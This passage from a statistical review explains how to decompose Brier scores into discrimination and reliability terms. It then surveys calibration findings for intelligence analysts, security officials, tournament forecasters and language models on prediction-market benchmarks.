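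D and R need no shuffling, because the order of the answers doesn't affect them, and an imaginary answer with zero probability adds nothing to Σpᵢ² or to p_r. The number of real answers does affect D, which can reach 0.25 with two equally likely answers and 0.4 with five. A topic with longer lists of answers may therefore have a higher mean D even if the forecaster knows just as much about it.

The tournament also required a new forecast on each question every day until the question closed, so each system made 8,968 forecasts. The organisers averaged the daily scores within each question and then averaged across questions, so that questions that stayed open longer did not count more. An analyst who calculates R from such forecasts should base its margin of error on the 76 questions, because the daily forecasts on one question share an outcome.

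The two-stage average can also bias R. Some questions close early if the event happens, so the number of days depends on the outcome. Suppose a question lasts up to two days, with a 10% chance of the event on each day that it has not yet happened. A perfectly reliable forecaster says 0.19 on the first day and, if the question is still open, 0.10 on the second. The expected total of R is zero. But if the analyst first averages R within each question, the single forecast in a one-day question gets twice the weight of each forecast in a two-day question, and the expected mean is +0.025. The forecaster seems over-confident because the weights depend on the outcome. Dividing each question's total by its planned number of days, which is known at the start, brings the expected value back to zero.

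## What the scores have shown about professional forecasters

Studies disagree about whether people who judge world affairs for a living are over-confident or diffident. Canadian intelligence analysts were diffident, while military and civilian security officials who answered a survey on similar subjects were severely over-confident. Forecasters in a three-year tournament were slightly over-confident. None of the three main studies used mean R, but their published figures show its sign and, for the analysts and the officials, its approximate size.

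### Canadian intelligence analysts

Mandel and Barnes scored forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made in their ordinary work on the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. Barnes directed their division and had given it a fixed scale of nine probabilities: 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. Mandel (2009) explains in *Canadian Perspectives* that analysts had to choose a number first and then translate it into words. Readers of the finished reports saw only the words, such as "very unlikely" for 0.1.

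The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Two experts from outside the division checked what had happened. The researchers removed forecasts without a number, forecasts too vague to mark as right or wrong and a few others, which left 1,514. One of these forecasts gave a probability of 0.1 that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

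The analysts' forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.074, with an uncertainty term of 0.240, resolution (RES) of 0.182 and Murphy's reliability (REL) of 0.016. About 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of one half. The signed confidence index, which compares confidence with the proportion of correct forecasts, was −0.076, so the analysts were diffident.

These figures also give an approximate mean R. If 94% of the forecasts were correct and the index was −0.076, average confidence was about 86%. Few forecasts were between 0.4 and 0.6, so most must have been nearer 0 or 1. Mixtures of those values with an average confidence of 86% have a mean D of roughly 0.09 to 0.12. Subtracting this from 0.074 gives a mean R between about −0.04 and −0.02. Calculating an exact value would require the individual forecasts, which Mandel and Barnes have released as open data.

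If the 1,514 forecasts were independent, the standard error of mean R would be at most 0.006, so chance alone would be a poor explanation. The true standard error is larger because several forecasts may depend on the same war or election.

The excluded forecasts do not seem to explain the good scores. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had ambiguous outcomes. When Mandel and Barnes included them, coding the outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. Separately, they treated forecasts worded too loosely to have a number as forecasts of 0.5, which gave a score of 0.097. Since R is always zero at 0.5, adding those forecasts would move mean R towards zero without changing its sign.

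The analysts were more diffident about harder questions. The median signed index was −0.106 for forecasts that experts rated as harder and −0.044 for easier ones. This is the opposite of the usual hard–easy effect, in which people look over-confident on hard questions. The analysts still told events from non-events well on the harder questions. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.913 for these and 0.966 for the easier ones, where 0.5 would mean no ability to tell them apart.

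The analysts were also more diffident about forecasts that mattered more to policy, with a median score of −0.071 compared with −0.044 for the rest. Difficulty and importance each affected their diffidence when the researchers allowed for the other. Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones, but experience made no clear difference to diffidence.

In *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, part of the same research programme, Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014) also identified diffidence as the main bias in 1,422 forecasts. In 2009, Mandel had presented an interim analysis of 580 forecasts, which had a REL of 0.014. Those 580 forecasts came from the same division and the first part of the same period, so these results are not independent confirmation.

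In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes extended the work to 3,622 forecasts expressed in words. They could score only 2,013 of them, after translating the words into numbers. The scored forecasts were again well calibrated but diffident.

When analysts express forecasts in words, their score depends on the probability assigned to each word. If 90% of the events they call "likely" happen, they look diffident when "likely" is taken to mean 75%, but perfectly calibrated when it is taken to mean 90%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, found that analysts were diffident whether or not they had assigned numbers. They also found that accuracy suffers substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the words.

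### Correcting diffident forecasts

An organisation that knows its forecasts are diffident can make them bolder before it sends them out. Mandel and Barnes tried this by raising the odds to a power a, as Baron and colleagues did with group averages. Among values of a from 1 to 3, 2.2 gave the lowest REL, reducing it from 0.016 to 0.0018. The transformation keeps the forecasts in the same groups, so resolution stays at 0.182 and the lower REL reduces the Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.060.

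The transformed numbers were not on the division's scale, so the researchers also moved each one to the nearest permitted value.

| Original forecast | After raising the odds to the power 2.2 | Nearest value on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |

Forecasts below one half move the same distance towards zero. The simplified version had a REL of 0.0021, almost as good as the exact formula's. In practice, an editor could replace one standard phrase with another.

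The last row of the table is risky because it turns a 90% chance into a certainty. Under the Brier score, forecasting 1 instead of 0.9 improves the average score only if the event happens more than 95% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the average penalty would be infinite if the event failed to happen even once. A forecast of 0.99 would avoid the infinite penalty, but the division's scale has no value between 0.9 and 1.

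Mandel and Barnes chose the power for their correction using the same outcomes they scored, so the correction would probably improve new forecasts by less. They advise other organisations to study their own records before correcting forecasts this way. They also warn that regular readers may already have learned to treat the analysts' forecasts as too cautious. If the organisation corrects the forecasts without telling those readers, they will still adjust for the caution and end up over-confident.

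### Security officials answering a survey

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 officials at four military colleges in Canada, Europe and the United States. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. About three quarters were serving officers and the rest were civilians. Each official judged the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements. Most statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Participation was above 90% in most classes, so the sample wasn't limited to people who enjoy forecasting.

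The officials were over-confident in all nineteen classes. The table gives the percentage of statements that proved true at four levels of stated probability, with the mean R that follows from each.

| Stated probability | Statements that were true | Mean R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 62% | +0.30 |
| 0.9 | 57% | +0.26 |
| 0.8 | 55% | +0.15 |
| 0.1 | 32% | +0.18 |

(The article's introduction gives 58% for the second row, which does not change the rounded mean R.) Officials who claimed complete certainty were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so mean R for those answers was above 0.25.

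The average official had a Brier score of 0.280, and 68% of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 0.5 every time. Anyone with a score above 0.25 must have a positive mean R, because D can't exceed 0.25. Friedman calculated that 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer, which implies a positive mean R for nearly all of them.

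In an experiment within the survey, 689 officials first read a short explanation that earlier classes had been over-confident, with a calibration curve as evidence. This took two minutes on average. Another 643 officials, chosen at random, began the survey without reading it.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.291 | 0.274 |
| Average distance of answers from 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
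| Range for mean R | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.14 |

The ranges for mean R are new calculations, based on D being 0.25 minus the squared distance of the answer from 0.5. The average distance limits the average squared distance to a range, and so limits mean R to a range too. Mean R almost certainly fell, even though the ranges overlap, because the Brier score improved while the answers became less certain.

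Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to the drop in certainty, so the explanation helped mainly by making the officials more cautious rather than better informed. They still scored worse than if they had answered 0.5 to every question. The officials answered immediately after reading, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts.

More caution would have improved the officials' scores only to a limited extent. The figures for those who saw no explanation imply that they would have scored best by moving each answer towards 0.5, keeping only a quarter to a third of its original distance. An answer of 0.9 would then become 0.60 to 0.64, close to the article's advice to treat something that seems likely as nearer 60% than 90%. Even then, their Brier score would have been no better than about 0.23, because they knew only a little about which statements were true, and less than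 their confident answers suggested.

The officials in the survey also over-predicted. For 280 questions, Friedman randomly gave some officials a statement and others its opposite, such as that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, or that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, so the officials overstated the chance that a statement was true by about five percentage points. Because the average answer was close to one half, this adds only about 0.005 to mean R. Nearly all of the officials' positive mean R came from exaggerating the differences between statements.

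### A forecasting tournament

Unlike the officials, who had one attempt and little reason to prepare, the volunteers in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) had months to research their answers and could change them at any time. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Most had a university degree, but forecasting was not their profession. A leaderboard ranked them by Brier score, and they received modest payments for taking part.

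Average confidence in the favoured answer was 65.4%, and that answer was right 63.3% of the time, so over-confidence was 2.1 percentage points. (The article's abstract gives 3%.) Moore and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that estimated over-confidence at 9%.

Claims of certainty account for much of the fault, roughly 1.2 of the 2.1 points. Forecasters said they were completely certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were wrong in 16% of those, so the mean R for those forecasts was 0.16. When forecasters said 95%, they were right 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened were especially unreliable.

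The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about fifteen, with or without an hour of training. The training covered probability, past frequencies and the dangers of over-confidence and excessive caution.

| Group | Confidence | Correct | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
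| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly made people less confident, while working in a team mainly made them more accurate. The benefit of training lasted through the tournament year. The difference in over-confidence between untrained teams and untrained individuals was not statistically significant.

Forecasters became more confident as each question approached its closing date, and their accuracy rose at about the same rate. But people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than newcomers, and those who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not clearly more accurate.

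### Weather forecasters and political experts

Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters with the American weather forecasters that Murphy and Winkler studied in 1977. The weather forecasters' average Brier score for rain the next day was 0.13, while the tournament forecasters scored 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on the last day. The researchers treat this as a sign of impressive calibration, but a Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are, and many political questions are nearly settled by their last day. The calibration curves are better evidence, and the tournament curve ran close to the diagonal over most of its range, as the weather forecasters' did.

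Political experts did much worse in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-term study, published in 2005. They were persistently over-confident, and people forecasting outside their own field were as accurate as the specialists. According to Mandel and Barnes, the best forecasters' predictions in that study explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, against 76% for the Canadian analysts. The typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency, measured as the square root of REL, was 12.7 percentage points for the analysts and about 17 for Tetlock's experts. The two groups therefore differed less in calibration than in their ability to tell which events would happen.

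### Why the signs disagree

The four studies of political judgement differ in several ways at once.

| Forecasters | Who set the questions | Did colleagues review the answers? | Regular scores? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian analysts | The analysts' own reports | Yes | No | Diffidence |
| Security officials | The researcher | No | No | Severe over-confidence |
| Tournament forecasters | The sponsor | Only in teams | Yes | Slight over-confidence |
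| Tetlock's experts | The researcher | No | No | Over-confidence |

Two differences in their tasks probably do not explain why the officials were over-confident and the analysts diffident. The officials mostly judged facts and gave numbers, while the analysts made predictions and published them in words. But Friedman also collected 2,546 predictions from the officials, who were even more over-confident about these than about facts. Some officials had to answer in words, and they were over-confident too. Of the statements they called "almost certain", 32% were false, which is too many on any reasonable reading of the phrase.

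The officials' profession isn't an obvious explanation either. Friedman compared one class with 775 members of the public who had taken the same survey online, and the two groups were about equally over-confident.

The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the disagreement. People who are right 94% of the time can't be over-confident by more than six percentage points, even if they claim certainty every time. Mandel made a similar point about the analysts in a 2014 article in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine. The officials had much more room for over-confidence, because statements they rated 80% to 95% likely were true only 55% to 62% of the time.

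Average confidence was about 86% for the analysts and 78% for the officials who saw no explanation, a much smaller difference than the one in accuracy. Someone who felt 80% sure of everything would look diffident in the Canadian reports and over-confident in the survey. These results fit the theory of Koehler, Brenner and Griffin that people pay too little attention to how predictable an outcome is.

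Two findings do not fit the theory. The tournament's sponsor chose difficult questions, preferring events with a chance between 10% and 90%, yet the forecasters lowered their confidence to match the difficulty. Within the Canadian reports, forecasters were more diffident on the harder questions, although the theory predicts that they would be less so.

*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* also tested whether the analysts did well because their topics were easy. Forecasts in the key judgements, the reports' most authoritative conclusions, were as good as those elsewhere. Forecasts of 5% or below and 95% or above, which should include the easiest ones, separated events from non-events less well than the other forecasts did. These results suggest that easy topics were not the main reason for the analysts' skill. But both tests cover only forecasts the analysts chose to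 make, so they don't show how the analysts would have done on questions set by an outsider.

The analysts were most diffident about hard and important questions, perhaps because they were more cautious where mistakes could have serious consequences. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and policymakers, whereas Tetlock's experts knew that researchers would analyse their answers anonymously. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made the analysts careful not to overstate what they knew. They don't think the analysts were simply avoiding firm predictions, because few of the forecasts were between 0.4 and 0.6.

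The link with importance supports this explanation but does not prove it, because nobody assigned importance at random. Important forecasts may, for example, have received more review. To test the explanation directly, researchers could tell a randomly chosen group of analysts that a forecast was going to a minister and tell the others that it was for internal use.

**Review by colleagues** could produce diffidence even if nobody was cautious. Mandel and Barnes describe each forecast as the work of an organisation, with contributions from the analyst, a manager and often other experts. If these people know different things, a number between their estimates will tend to be too cautious, as in the earlier example of the two doctors. Review may also remove careless answers, which raise mean R. But carelessness alone could hardly explain the officials' score, because their answers would have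 needed random errors with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

Friedman similarly suggests that the results differ because organisations may check their members' natural over-confidence and even overcorrect it. But official review does not always have that effect. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgements about nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' formal assessments. The early judgements were quite over-confident, although later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's study of 99 other American intelligence forecasts found over-confidence on some subjects and diffidence on others.

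Untrained teams in the tournament were slightly more confident than untrained individuals, which also gives little support to the idea that discussion makes people cautious. But those teams met only online, and each member could submit a different forecast, so they were not much like a government office.

Differences in feedback help explain how well calibrated forecasters are more than whether they err towards over-confidence or diffidence. Weather forecasters, who learn the outcome within a day or so, and tournament forecasters, who saw their scores regularly, were both well calibrated. The Canadian analysts and the security officials had no such regular feedback, yet one group was over-confident and the other diffident. The tournament could not isolate the effect of receiving scores because everyone received them, and extra years of experience did not improve calibration.

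Who takes part may matter too. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) compares intelligence reports with a market in which analysts volunteer to forecast. The market may attract people who like working with numbers and are better at it, while report writers are under more pressure to justify their conclusions. The same difficulty affects any comparison between the tournament's volunteers and the officials, nearly all of whom took the survey as part of a course.

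The randomised experiments show that a short warning, an hour of training and teamwork can improve forecasts. They do not show why the Canadian analysts were diffident while the officials were over-confident. Mandel warned in his magazine article that the many differences between the Canadian study and Tetlock's make quick explanations unreliable. Researchers could separate the effects of review from those of the questions by recording an analyst's probability before anyone else sees it and again after review, and by giving the same questions to officials in a quick survey.

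Until someone does this, applying one group's correction to another could make the second group's forecasts much worse. When the officials said 0.9, they were right 57% of the time, which gave those answers an average Brier score of 0.35. Moving the answers to 0.6, as Friedman's advice implies, would have reduced the score to 0.25. The power that worked for the Canadian forecasts would have moved them to 0.99 and raised the score to 0.42.

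## What the scores have shown about language models that forecast

When published figures show the direction of a language model's errors, the model is usually over-confident. But many studies report only unsigned measures, such as Murphy's reliability (REL), which do not show this. None of the studies below gives mean R, so the values here were calculated from their figures.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on future events. The questions closed in October and November 2025, and the answer to 40% of them was "yes". Each model gave a yes or no answer and a probability. Nel published the forecasts and outcomes grouped into ten bands of probability, which is enough to estimate mean R.

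Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227 and a mean D of about 0.174, so its mean R was about 0.05. If the questions were independent, Z is about 5, so chance is a poor explanation for an R this large. Claude was over-confident at both ends of the scale. Events it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, and events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time.

The figures for GPT-5.2 need careful interpretation because the model apparently gave its confidence in its own answer, when the prompt asked for the probability of "yes". A confident "no" would then have been recorded as a confident "yes". Of the model's 300 recorded probabilities of "yes", 299 were above one half. If it had expected "yes" all 299 times, it would have been right about 40% of the time, but 65% of its answers were right. The other models' records show the same fault to varying degrees, Claude's only slightly.

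This fault does not change D, because D is the same for p and 1 − p, but it inflates R. Nel also reports how often each model's high-confidence answers were wrong, which allows a rough correction.

| Model | Mean confidence | Correct answers | Mean R as recorded | Mean R, roughly corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
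| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 0.21 | 0.13 |

All five models are over-confident with or without the correction, but the correction changes by how much. GPT-5.2's Brier score would be about 0.25 instead of the published 0.433, close to the 0.24 earned by forecasting 40% every time. Nel concluded that extended reasoning harms calibration. The three models with enhanced reasoning (Kimi, GPT-5.2 and Qwen) are still the most over-confident after the correction, but five models from five companies differ in too many ways to show that reasoning is the cause.

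### Three thousand Polymarket questions

In September 2026, Li, Li and Cong put 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to four Claude models and two smaller Qwen models (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*). The models saw only the question and could not search for news. About half the questions had closed by the end of 2024, so the Claude models might have learned the outcomes in training. The rest closed on or after 30 June 2025. Li and colleagues give Murphy's terms for Claude Opus, with 95% intervals in brackets, but do not specify which of the two versions they tested.

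| | Closed by end of 2024 | Closed from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (REL) | 0.023 (0.016 to 0.034) | 0.012 (0.007 to 0.021) |
| Resolution (RES) | 0.048 (0.040 to 0.061) | 0.034 (0.027 to 0.045) |
| Uncertainty (UNC) | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus had a better Brier score on the later questions only because their outcomes were less evenly balanced. It beat the base rate by 0.026 on the earlier questions and by 0.022 on the later ones. It was worse at distinguishing events from non-events on the later questions, as we would expect if it remembered some of the earlier outcomes. Its calibration seems better there, although the two intervals for REL overlap.

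Li and colleagues do not report the forecasts by probability level, so the direction of the miscalibration is unknown. But a small REL limits how far mean R can be from zero. For the later questions, the limits are roughly −0.03 and 0.08, so Opus could have been mildly diffident or clearly over-confident.

Newer Claude models did no better than older ones. All four scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the later questions, and Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. They also tended to do badly on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their squared errors. Averaging their forecasts would therefore remove less error than averaging forecasts with unrelated errors.

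### Newer models and narrower subjects

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) includes the newest models in these studies. It tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and five open-weight models on 287 questions. The models had to forecast as if it were 1 July 2026, using search tools designed to hide anything published later. The five best had Brier scores of roughly 0.17 to 0.19, and the leaders matched the market on 54 questions with a Polymarket price. But on about a quarter of all the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5.

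Wang and colleagues measured calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and averaging the absolute gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened. This expected calibration error is unsigned, like REL, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 is over-confident.

DeepSeek was severely over-confident in forecasting whether cancer trials would be completed, even though it and the other models (Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini) all underestimated the chance of completion on average. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 for 85% of the trials and had a Brier score of 0.223. D is zero for forecasts of 0 or 1 and at most 0.25 for the rest, so mean D was below 0.04 and mean R was above 0.18.

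Noise explains part of DeepSeek's result. When the researchers asked about 150 trials six times each, DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0 and 1 for 21% of them. For every model, the forecast for a typical trial varied by only about two percentage points, which would add less than 0.001 to mean R. Averaging repeated answers would therefore help DeepSeek much more than the others.

Football forecasts showed the opposite pattern. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents forecasting the tournament's 104 matches were all under-confident about their favourites. The average gap ranged from about 7 percentage points for Gemini to 12 for Claude. But favourites also won more often than the betting odds implied, and a tournament with few upsets can make a well-calibrated forecaster look diffident. The agents also mostly picked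 the same teams, so their four results are little better evidence than one.

*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in football forecasts by seven model versions. But its calibration curves use the average forecast of all seven, and averaging hides over-confidence in the individual models.

### The effect of the prompt

The same model can be over-confident or diffident, depending on how researchers ask the question. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with summaries of recent news. When asked directly, most were over-confident about events they rated as likely. Lu also asked them to write a scene in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome after the event. With this prompt, two Claude Sonnet models were extremely diffident, giving about 50% to events that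 happened 80% of the time. This fault would barely affect mean R, which hardly responds to errors in forecasts near 50%.

Probabilities read from a model's internal activity may also be better than the ones it writes down. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate probabilities from the internal activity of two GLM models. The probes had a much lower calibration error than the written probabilities. Some of the gain may come from training the probes, which can correct a bias as ordinary recalibration does.

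False memories are another possible source of error. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models. Forecasts were worst on subjects where the model misremembered how similar past events had turned out, and less poor where it could not recall them. The researchers warn that the false memories and the poor forecasts could have a common cause, such as thin coverage in the training data.

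### A panel of model personas

Organisations often use the Delphi method to estimate risks with no track record. Experts give estimates anonymously, read a summary of one another's reasons and revise their answers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with one language model playing five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer.

The researchers tested calibration on quantities with known answers. They asked the personas what share of a set of cybersecurity tasks an AI agent had solved, given descriptions and results for other agents. The forecast was the average of the five first-round answers, and each task counted as a yes/no event. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the Brier score was about 0.13, with a REL of 0.006, a resolution of 0.040 and an uncertainty of 0.163.

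The personas therefore gained much more by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones than they lost through miscalibration. The sample is smaller than it looks, because the 36,661 task results come from only 73 agent-and-benchmark combinations, and one benchmark supplies 95% of them. The personas were also estimating existing success rates, which may be easier than forecasting events. The published terms do not show whether the personas were over-confident or diffident.

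Personas played by the same language model disagree less than experts with different knowledge do. In another test, the personas' forecasts differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points, so averaging them would lower mean R by only about 0.001. Changing the underlying model made twice as much difference as changing the persona.

### A diffident adviser

An adviser's calibration can also affect the people who see its forecasts. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. The adviser was an image classifier, not a language model, and was right about 94% of the time.

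The novices first judged 100 images and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw the classifier's prediction after each. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy (REL 0.036). A second group saw recalibrated probabilities (REL 0.005), and a third saw only the classifier's classifications, without probabilities. Finally, everyone judged new images without help.

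The novices were badly over-confident at first. Nearly half of their answers were at most 0.1 or at least 0.9, which implies a mean R of at least about 0.08. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its REL fell from 0.063 to 0.041 and its log-odds calibration slope rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so it was still over-confident, but much less so.

The novices' resolution rose by 0.010, but this gain was not clearly larger than in the other groups. They seem to have copied the classifier's general caution without learning which cells were hard to judge. A diffident adviser would probably not help people who are already diffident. The experiment also tested everyone within a single session, so the improvement may not last.

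### How the comparisons can mislead

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that a Brier score depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives 50% for each of the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who gives 5% for every rare event, but improves the Brier score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 overall and appears better.

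So the scores of 0.227 on Kalshi, 0.193 on Polymarket and 0.13 for the personas can't be used to rank the models. It helps a little to compare each score with the penalty for always forecasting the base rate of the same questions. The models' scores were about 6%, 10% and 21% lower than that penalty, respectively, but some questions leave more room for skill than others.

Calibration measures can also penalise a useful forecast. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. Someone who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster is worse calibrated on both measures, with REL rising from zero to 0.0005 and mean R falling from zero to −0.0007, yet the Brier score improves from 0.0099 to 0.0085. The low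 REL of Claude Opus on the later Polymarket questions therefore doesn't by itself show that it forecast well, since its resolution was also low.

Questions from one period often depend on the same events, so a model can rank highly by gambling on one outcome. Before an election, a model that treats one candidate's victory as certain may top the rankings if that candidate wins, while a well-calibrated rival finishes in the middle. All of Wang and colleagues' questions start from the same day, and the KalshiBench questions closed within 46 days of one another. Rankings from either set could change in another period, and the Z of 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 is probably too high.

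Models may also have seen the answers in training. Li and colleagues used the same date to separate earlier from later questions for all their models, but the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran until January 2026. About 480 of that model's 1,152 later questions had closed by then, although it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5.

The Brier scores that Lu compares do not show that expert forecasters were better than OpenAI's o3. The experts' 0.0225 is their median score per question, while o3's 0.1352 appears to be an average. The experts' average was 0.1573, on fewer questions.

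A similar dispute concerns ForecastBench, which compares models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result because it owns the trademark "Superforecaster", objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. For market questions, ForecastBench also gives the models the current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested did worse than that price and none clearly beat it.

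Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring a model's advantage over the crowd. *Foresight Arena* does this by subtracting the model's Brier score from the market's on the same questions. Uncertainty cancels, which leaves

advantage = (model's RES − market's RES) + (market's REL − model's REL).

This separates better information from better calibration. Subtracting the model's mean D and mean R from the market's would give two differences that add up to the same total, and the two mean R values would also show whether the model or the market was over-confident.
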